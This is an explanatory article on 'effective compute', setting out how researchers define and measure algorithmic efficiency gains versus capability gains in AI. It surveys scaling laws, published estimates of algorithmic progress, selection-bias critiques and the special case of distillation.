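# Effective compute and the difference between efficiency gains and capability gains in AI

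## Compute, algorithms and the two kinds of gain

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) get better systems by using more computation to build them or by finding methods that make better use of the computation they have. Computation is fairly easy to count, but improvements in method have no natural unit because they take so many forms, such as a new network design, cleaner data, or a program that keeps the chips busier. Researchers who measure AI progress therefore express an improvement in method as the extra computation that would have had the same effect. They use the term "effective compute" for the amount of physical computation multiplied by a factor that accounts for these improvements. This practice treats a method that makes AI cheaper and a method that makes AI better as the same sort of thing, which they are in the simplest case.

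### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. To train the network, the developer feeds it examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. For a language model, the examples are mostly text split into short pieces (tokens). Most of the work is pre-training, which uses a huge and varied body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

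Inference is running a model after it has been trained. The developer pays for training compute once per model and for inference compute every time the model runs.

The compute used to train a model and to run it is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating both. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of data, and running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes. The paper's largest language models had 1.5 billion parameters and its largest dataset had 23 billion tokens, so training a model of that size on one pass through the data would take roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Writing a thousand-token answer with that model would take about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, so the training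 run would use as much compute as about 70 million such answers.

Those numbers are small by present standards. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the Safety Report as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about half a million times the compute of the run in the example, or nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

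### Performance as a curve

Relating computation to a language model's quality requires a way to measure quality. The most basic measure is the model's loss, or prediction error, and a lower loss is better. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69. If it gives a probability of one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

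Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. In their fit,

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute, used as well as possible, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. They report that the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. A regularity of this kind goes by the name of a scaling law.

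Because the exponent is small, it takes a large increase in compute to lower the loss substantially. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The loss also cannot keep falling toward zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore adds a floor to the formula, a loss that no amount of compute removes. It also describes the law as a local empirical model whose slope differs between experimental settings.

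Users care less about an AI system's loss than about what it can do, which developers test with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that are scored. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes "performance", a hard metric such as loss, from "capabilities", the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, while a capability may appear suddenly once performance crosses some threshold. Benchmarks fall between the two and are imperfect evidence of usefulness. The Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests before release and worse in real conditions.

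Scores also depend on how much inference compute the tester allows. Reasoning systems, which generate long intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems partly because they use more of it. A curve of performance against training compute is meaningful only if the tester holds inference compute steady or reports it.

### Throughput, efficiency and capability

An engineer can rewrite a kernel, one of the low-level routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip, so that the chip spends less time idle. The model does the same computation and produces essentially the same outputs, but the job finishes sooner or needs fewer chips. This is a throughput gain. It leaves the FLOP count unchanged, because FLOPs count arithmetic operations regardless of how long they take. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*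 that such gains also have a hard limit, since a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

An efficiency gain means reaching an already achieved level of performance with fewer resources. Broadly defined, this includes throughput gains, since chip-hours are a resource, but the gains that matter most for effective compute reduce the computation itself. Efficiency gains have been very large. Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both contributed to that fall. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026, matching the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, took one seven-hundredth of the original training compute. Hardware prices don't affect this figure because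 it measures the amount of arithmetic.

A capability gain occurs when a model reaches a level of performance that no earlier model had reached, by whatever means. GPT-4, which Pilz and colleagues describe as the first training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, showed abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding that earlier models had lacked. Much of that improvement presumably came from greater spending. The capability gains that matter for the comparison with efficiency gains are those that come from a better method on an unchanged budget.

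### A method that halves the cost

Suppose a laboratory's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has a loss of 2.00, and no other laboratory has a better model. The first laboratory's researchers then find a training method that reaches 2.00 with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The laboratory can train the same model again with half the compute, or use the same compute as before to train a better model. With the new method, 10²⁵ FLOP gives the result that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. Using the scaling exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, that is a loss of about 1.93, which nobody had reached before.

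In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call an algorithm two times better than another when it gets the same result with half the compute. They estimate that language-model research halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Under the definitions above, the discovery is an efficiency gain if the laboratory keeps the savings and a capability gain if it spends them. But the discovery and its code are the same in both cases, and it would be odd if the nature of the discovery depended on a later budget decision.

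An essay in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, plots capability against training compute as a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left. Read across, the chart then shows that each level of capability needs less compute, and read upwards, it shows that the same compute yields more capability. Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given performance the "access effect" and the rising performance available for a given level of spending the "performance effect". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen, and separately how fast capability has risen at a fixed compute budget (a median of about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own scale).

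The laboratory in this example seems to have found one improvement with two uses. Effective compute rests on this intuition, which is hard to dispute here.

This example assumes, however, that the laboratory already spends as much as anyone. A university group with a thousandth of the budget could use the same method to train a better model than it could before, but larger developers would have surpassed that model long ago. The group's own curve would move up just as far without moving the frontier. Pilz and colleagues base their account of how AI spreads on this asymmetry, in which a single advance lets small developers reach old capabilities and the largest developers reach new ones.

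The example also applies only where performance can still improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so halving the cost of training one today does little besides save money. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, the access effect remains at a performance ceiling while the performance effect fades.

With distillation, the method itself limits the capability it can produce. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the training compute. The Safety Report notes that the technique cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs a stronger model to begin with. Epoch AI's essay makes the same point using the curve. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation shifts the curve left, so existing capabilities take less compute, but it gives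 no access to higher capabilities at 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory could halve the cost of its model this way, but it could not use distillation to turn the savings into a more capable one.

### More copies or better systems

Whether the discovery counts as an efficiency gain or a capability gain matters once AI systems start doing AI research. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI, and some forecasters think this loop could become strong enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's essay describes the systems in the loop as getting smarter "or more numerous", and which of the two happens makes a large difference.

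If the compute needed to run a model halves, the same chips can run twice as many copies, each as capable as before. If the model instead becomes more capable while needing the same compute, the chips run the same number of copies, but each can do more. Forecasters have to decide how these two gains compare.

Halving the compute needed to train a model does not necessarily double the number of copies a laboratory can run. By the rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A method that reaches a loss of 2.00 with half the tokens halves training compute, but the model is the same size and takes just as much compute to run. A method that reaches the same loss with half the parameters halves the compute for both training and running, so the same hardware can run twice as many copies.

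Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks it is a mistake to treat more copies of an AI system as a substitute for a better one. The standard economic model of research adds up all research effort into a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In Tadepalli's alternative model, efficiency gains work like population growth among automated researchers, while capability gains increase the share of research tasks that AI can perform. A self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware then requires both efficiency and capability to grow fast enough, and neither can make up for a shortfall in the other.

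This does not quite settle the status of the halved-cost method, because Tadepalli draws the boundary between efficiency and capability in an unusual place. If a model writes better code with the same compute, he counts that as an efficiency gain, because he treats better output and lower compute use as interchangeable within a single task. He contrasts this with the plainer usage of the forecasters Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who count getting better at a task the system could already attempt as a capability improvement. Two people could therefore agree about everything the new model does and still disagree about which kind of gain it represents. Cunningham and colleagues instead define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed for a given capability. They then let efficiency and training compute jointly determine how capable the AI is, so an efficiency gain makes the system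 more capable almost by definition.

The underlying question is whether a software improvement can be described by a single multiple of training compute that determines both how much it saves and how much more capability it makes possible. Answering it requires an exact definition of effective compute and an account of how researchers measure it, because the argument that efficiency and capability are one quantity depends on both. That argument also needs several premises that hold automatically in the halved-cost example. Faster code, cheaper training and cheaper running must be measurable on one scale. A method's advantage must be about the same at every amount of compute, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) disputes for some of the most important innovations. The old method must be able to reach the new level of capability given enough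 compute, and compute must be able to replace whatever else the improvement supplied, such as data. Models of AI takeoff, estimates of the returns to software research and proposals to limit training compute all rely on some of these premises, usually without stating them.

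## How effective compute is defined and measured

Plot the performance of an old training method against the compute it uses, and do the same for a new method. Choose a point on the old curve and call its compute C. If the new method reaches the same performance with compute C/f, then f is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method over the old one. Writing P for performance,

P_new(C / f) = P_old(C)

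A method that halves the cost of training has f = 2.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by f, the efficiency gain over a reference method. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods 50 times as efficient as those of 2022. The run's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, because a developer still using the methods of 2022 would need that much compute to train an equally good model. The figure depends on the reference method, just as a price in "real" dollars depends on the base year. If methods improved by a factor of 10 between 2022 and 2024 and by a factor of 5 after that, the same run has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2024 as the reference year.

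Forecasters mostly quote growth rates, which avoid this difficulty as long as gains multiply in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on progress beyond human-level AI, multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year.

The definition above compares two methods by scaling the new one down. Another way is to scale the old one up and ask how much compute it would need to match the new method at C. The two comparisons give the same number if f is the same at every scale, but can differ otherwise. Ho (2024) warns in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that people often conflate them. Effective compute is based on the second comparison, because the 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the example is the compute for a hypothetical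 run with 2022 methods.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) defined effective compute by imagining someone scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, enough data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Hernandez and Brown had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but dropped the question because nobody could observe the answer. The scaled-up 2012 model is about as hard to observe, so in practice researchers either measure the scaled-down comparison and assume it carries over, or extrapolate a scaling law.

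Most of them also have to infer f from models that other people trained for other purposes. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Here, algorithmic progress is the rise in capability that the rise in training compute does not explain. This remainder includes the effects of better data as well as better algorithms. It also includes any error about compute, since a researcher who underestimates the effect of compute will credit the difference to software.

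### Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, came closest to measuring f directly. They set as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained open-source versions of later networks until each reached that accuracy, and counted the FLOP each needed.

The most efficient network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, matched AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the training compute. It used 22 times fewer passes through the data and half the arithmetic per pass. Efficiency therefore rose 44-fold over seven years, doubling about every 16 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year. Hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

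This method needs no statistical model, but small choices still change the result. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown adjusted the newer networks' learning rate, which sets how large a step the training algorithm takes, and this often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold with little effect on final accuracy. The count also leaves out throughput gains from better use of chips and savings from less precise arithmetic.

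Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the growth in physical compute, about 300,000-fold, by the 25-fold efficiency gain that networks had achieved by 2018. They call this part of the paper speculative and suspect that 25 is too low, because it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible. Similarly, they guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at Go could have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did, a gain that a measurement starting with AlphaGo would miss.

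### A scaling law with the calendar in it

Ho and colleagues replaced retraining with statistics. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose loss on standard collections of text was known, along with their size, training data and publication date. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D,

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

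where E is the floor, or irreducible loss. They then assumed that software progress makes each parameter and each token count for more as time passes, at a constant exponential rate. With Y for the year of publication and Y₀ for a reference year, the law becomes

L = E + A / (N · e^(g_N (Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D · e^(g_D (Y − Y₀)))^β

The expressions in brackets are "effective" parameters and "effective" data. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if physical compute stays constant.

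Their halving time of about eight months comes from this fit, which gives 8.4 months with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3, and later writers usually round it to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a matching range of roughly 2–6× a year from a 2024 study. The 8.4-month estimate comes from one of about 90 equations they tried. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

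Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that software improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues say that no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The 22,000 figure comes from compounding many small estimated gains, and they doubt that anyone could use a gain that large to train a tiny model to the level of a very large one.

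They also estimate the compute-equivalent gain from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In their data, a transformer has a loss 4.6% lower than other designs of the same size trained on the same data. Compute lowers loss so slowly in their fit that achieving the same reduction with compute alone would take 7.2 times as much, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This estimate depends as much on the assumed slope of the curve as on the improvement itself. Under the scaling exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues, the same 4.6% would be equivalent to only about 2.6 times as much compute.

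### A slope borrowed from twelve models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that slope separately. Developers now saturate most benchmarks within a year or two, so the paper first combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale that can measure capability for longer. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high setting, scores 2.65.

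The second step relates capability to training compute F,

capability = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from scaling, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, the paper uses three families of models from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each with four models of different sizes that share one training recipe. Software is constant within a family, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model from its capability and compute. Among frontier models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

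Fixing k means assuming that every developer, in every year and at every scale, would get the same capability gain from ten times the compute as Meta got with these twelve models. Software progress can then shift the line but not change its slope. The paper calls this assumption its most crucial shortcoming, and had too little data to test how gains vary with scale.

The estimates depend heavily on k. If k is 0.168, the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to about 500 times as much effective compute. With the 0.20 that the paper finds for LLaMA 2, the figure is about 190 times, and with the 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1 it is over 6,000. A lower k raises the estimate of software progress in two ways: it attributes more of the observed improvement to software, and it makes each unit of improvement correspond to more compute. The estimated yearly gain is 4× (95% interval 1 to 10) using LLaMA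 2 alone, 5× (2 to 10) using the first LLaMA family and 20× (7 to 50) using LLaMA 3.1. The paper presents the last figure as suspect but gives no strong reason to exclude it.

The average slope is at least consistent with what is known about compute growth. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If 0.30 of that came from software, the remaining 0.25 implies that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that the Safety Report gives for the largest models.

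### Catching up with an old frontier

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returned to fixed targets, this time with recent language models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), Scher selects the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fits a line through their compute over time. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed for that level of capability.

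The median slope is 16× a year. An average that gives more weight to the thresholds Scher trusts comes to 57×, hence the 60 in the title. After allowing for other evidence, Scher expects 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The individual lines give erratic rates of decline in required compute. At 50 points the rate is 2.1× a year, but that line rests on two models released five weeks apart. At 45 points it is about 30,000× a year, partly because Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, was the first to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute, a month after Grok 4's release. At that rate, required compute would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

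A critic replying to Scher's post argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both widely thought to use compute inefficiently, were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 60× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median therefore looks fairly robust for this dataset, and the weighted average much less so.

It is less clear how much of the 16× belongs in effective compute. Scher separates "catch-up" progress, the decline in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached, from progress at the frontier, and claims to measure only the first. Catch-up includes distillation and the use of strong models to write training data for weaker ones. Scher sees no reason to exclude these, since developers will keep using old models to build new ones. Including them is reasonable when forecasting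 how fast capabilities spread, but a leading laboratory can't count on the same multiplier because distillation can't advance the frontier.

Scher uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort but counts only training compute, leaving out inference compute. As a check, the post compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests, which implies that the training compute needed fell by about 40× a year. But the newer model uses many more tokens to reach its answers, which makes it more expensive to run, so some of the apparent saving in training is shifted to the user.

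### The choice of target

Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy and drawing lines through an index both require choosing a target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why this choice biases the result. If the target is easy, an early model can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is hard, an early model might need almost unlimited compute, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. In an analysis of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which Ho reproduces, the estimated halving time varies by a factor of ten depending on the target accuracy.

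The bias is sometimes smaller. Hernandez and Brown checked for it by repeating their calculation at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and got a doubling time of 17 months instead of 16. Changing the task made far more difference. In machine translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months.

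A fitted scaling law needs no target level of performance because it averages over all levels. Erdil and Besiroglu's version gives a halving time of nine months for ImageNet, and Tadepalli quotes its 95% interval as 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate for the same benchmark, 16 months, is nearly twice as long but well within that interval. Fitting a scaling law requires assuming its shape, however, and Ho doubts that any of the usual shapes is exactly right.

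Developers also train newer models on material that resembles popular benchmarks, which nobody did for models that came out before those benchmarks existed. The newer models then look more efficient than they would on unfamiliar work. This problem affects Scher's index more than the older measure of loss on ordinary text, because several of the index's ten benchmarks are recent tests of tasks that hardly anyone trained for in 2023.

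### Laboratories with unequal software

The equation of Ho and colleagues gives every laboratory the same software quality in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is false and that the error could distort their estimate in either direction. To see why, leave out the terms for model size and irreducible loss, take logarithms, and add a term ε for how much better or worse a laboratory's software is than the average for its year:

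ln L = ln B − β · (ln D + g_D (Y − Y₀) + ε)

A researcher can look up the loss, the data and the year, but not ε. This is a problem if ε is related to the amount of data, which it probably is, because laboratories decide how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

If the laboratories with the best software also use the most data, a regression will attribute the gains from both to data alone. The estimate of β will then be too high, leaving less improvement to attribute to the passage of time, so the estimated rate of software progress will be too low. But if good software lets a laboratory lead the market without scaling much, while its rivals use more data to make up for worse software, the regression will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate software progress.

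Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates. When true progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between software quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Experiments that hold algorithms fixed, so that selection can't affect the result, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. This gap is a clue to the direction of the actual bias. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill's first-pass conclusion is that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate about ninefold. If that applied to their whole estimate, growth of 2.7× a year would shrink to about 12% a year. Whitfill doesn't go that far, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues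 attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

Newer evidence supports the critique's premise but does not settle its direction. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability, while the software progress they all shared over the period studied was only 7.5-fold. Given these differences, even a moderate link between software quality and scale could outweigh the trend. The paper also finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold when advances specific to particular developers and models are counted along with the shared ones.

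The *Rosetta Stone* paper avoids this possible bias by estimating k within single model families, whose models share one recipe, but its estimate then depends on twelve models from one company. Whitfill would prefer experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the compute at random.

### The figures in 2026

In a later review, Epoch AI concedes that Whitfill's argument is potentially devastating for the 2024 study. With updated data, that study's interval widens to between 1.5× and 64× a year, though its central estimate remains 3×. Epoch AI's best guess is that, once post-training is included, the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate rests mainly on different methods all giving a factor of several per year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them use models that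 developers chose to build and publish, and so may share the same errors.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses experiments to estimate a narrower quantity, the progress from algorithms alone with data and model size held fixed. Its estimate is lower, at about 1.6× a year.

| Source | Yearly gain | Interval | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | None given | Image classifiers, 2012–2019, at AlexNet's accuracy; training arithmetic only |
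| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); with updated data 1.5–64× | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023; algorithms and data quality together |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1–50× across three model families | Mostly pre-training, some post-training; leaves out distilled models |
| Scher | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2–200× (80%) around an overall guess of 20× | Catch-up, 2023–2025; includes distillation, post-training and heavier use of inference compute |
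| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Judgement covering all training compute |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | None given | Algorithms alone, at fixed data and model size |

Published figures can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that imply similar halving times. Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training implies eight months, a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, implies six, and an estimate from the falling price of running models implies seven and a half.

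Writers who use these estimates in other work tend to pick one without adjusting for what it includes. *From AGI to ASI* uses 3× for algorithms in its tenfold growth of effective compute, although it also cites an estimate of 6×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, puts the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability at between 3× and 60×. Over five years, the low end compounds to a factor of about 240 and the high end to nearly 800 million. The high end comes from Scher's catch-up figures, which suit estimates of how soon a small developer could reproduce a dangerous model. They are the wrong multiplier for the effective compute of a laboratory trying to build a model better than any in existence.

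## The argument that efficiency and capability are one quantity

Suppose that an AI system's capability depends only on its effective compute. Write C for physical training compute and A for the quality of the software, meaning its compute-equivalent gain over some reference method. Then

capability = g(A · C)

where g is an increasing function, so that more effective compute always gives a better system. If this formula is right, every efficiency gain is also a potential capability gain, and the proof takes only a few lines.

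Because g is increasing, each level of capability p corresponds to one amount of effective compute, E(p). The physical compute a developer needs for that level is

C = E(p) / A

Doubling A therefore halves C, whatever the level. Now hold the budget C fixed instead. Doubling A raises effective compute from A · C to 2A · C, and since g is increasing,

g(2A · C) > g(A · C)

so capability rises at every budget. The converse holds too. If new software gives a better system on the same budget, A must have gone up, and a higher A makes every level cheaper.

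In the laboratory example, the new method reached a loss of 2.00 with half the compute. The comparison of the two methods below uses the scaling exponent from Kaplan and colleagues.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.14 | 2.07 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.93 | 1.87 |

The new method's losses are the old method's losses moved up by one row. On a chart where each doubling of compute takes up the same width, the new curve is the old one moved left by one doubling. If the curve is a straight line, moving it left looks the same as moving it up. The *Rosetta Stone* paper relies on this when it converts a rise in software quality into a multiple of compute. On its line, doubling efficiency is the same change as adding about 0.12 units of capability. If the curve bends, moving it left raises it a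 lot where it is steep and hardly at all where it is flat.

Nobody has trained a model with the old method at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the 1.93 in the bottom row is an extrapolation. The laboratory can check that the new method halves the compute needed to reach 2.07 and 2.00, because both methods have reached those levels. The proof turns this efficiency gain into a capability gain only by using the formula to extend the same saving to levels that nobody has reached.

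### The five premises

A weaker version of the result requires much weaker assumptions. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) proved it for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, and Pilz and colleagues took their access and performance effects from that paper. Let f(d) be the performance that a method gets from d examples, and assume that more data always helps. A more data-efficient method gets as much from d examples as the old one got from some larger number h(d), so its performance is f(h(d)). Since h(d) is larger than d, performance rises for every size of dataset. If h has no jumps, the new method also does at least as well with slightly fewer than d examples as the old one did with d, so reaching the old performance takes less data.

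The argument doesn't require h to multiply every dataset by the same number. For transfer learning, in which a developer uses training on one dataset to do better on another, Tucker and colleagues suggest that the gain may resemble adding a fixed quantity of data. If the earlier training is worth a million examples, a developer with 1,000 examples has the equivalent of about a thousand times as many, while a developer with a million has the equivalent of twice as many. Both can do better with the data they have, or as well as before with less, even though the multiplier is different for each.

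So "cheaper at every level" and "better at every budget" go together under very mild conditions. The claim that they are one quantity, with one number giving the size of both, needs five premises:

1. Capability is a single number.
2. The old and new methods differ by the same factor at every scale.
3. The old method could reach the new level if it had enough compute.
4. The developer can reinvest the savings, because no other input runs short.
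5. The multiplier always refers to the same kind of compute.

If capability is not a single number, "the same level" has no clear meaning, and A depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown's own measurements suggest that it does, since efficiency rose much faster in machine translation than in image recognition.

If the efficiency factor A changes with scale, the new algorithm still improves performance, but the compute saving at one budget no longer gives the size of the improvement at another. If the old method could never reach the new level, a possibility that Epoch AI raises for early image classifiers, A has no finite value at that level. The performance effect still holds, because Pilz and colleagues assume only that newer algorithms do better than older ones at any given budget, not that an older algorithm could ever catch up.

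A laboratory that saves half its compute may need more text to reinvest that compute in a longer training run, and Pilz and colleagues cite a projection that high-quality language data could run out by 2026. They add that algorithmic advances often reduce the need for data as well, so the discovery that saved the compute may also ease the data shortage. The premise about the kind of compute matters because a method can halve the compute needed to train a model without changing the compute needed to run it.

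### Distillation

The equivalence looks safest when a developer has clearly found a way to produce the same model with less compute, as seems to happen in distillation. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from the language model BERT and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Ignoring the lost 3% of capability, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 33.

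With an efficiency factor of 33, the formula predicts too large an improvement. If the laboratory in the example could distil its 10²⁵-FLOP model at the same rate, a student would need 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.00. The formula then predicts that using the full 10²⁵ FLOP for distillation would match using 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method, for a loss of about 1.68. But the student is learning from a teacher whose loss is 2.00, and in the simplest case it stays at 2.00 however much more compute the laboratory uses. The student's capability rises steeply with compute up to the teacher's level and then stays flat. Capability is therefore no longer an increasing function of compute, so the proof can't conclude that a method that needs less compute to reach a given loss will also produce a better model with the full amount.

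For this reason Epoch AI says that its definition of effective compute "breaks down somewhat" for distilled models. It also points out that researchers usually count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. With the teacher's compute included, DistilBERT took 103% as much compute as BERT, so the gain of 33 becomes a small loss.

Charging all of the teacher's compute to one student can understate the gain from distillation, since a developer can distil one large model many times. If ten students split the teacher's compute, each student's total is about 13% of the teacher's compute, a gain of nearly eight. With a hundred students, it is 4%, a gain of 25. The multiplier for distillation therefore depends on how many students a developer makes, which is unrelated to how good the technique is. This makes it a poor candidate for A, which should describe the software.

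Distillation may account for a large part of the efficiency gains that people measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the fall in the cost of running a model of given ability is real and mostly due to developers distilling ever-better frontier models into "mini" versions. If so, the capability gain comes first, in the large model, and the efficiency gain follows from it, which is the reverse of the order in the proof. A forecaster who treats the falling cost as software progress and uses it to predict the next frontier model is then partly predicting frontier progress from the effects of earlier frontier progress.

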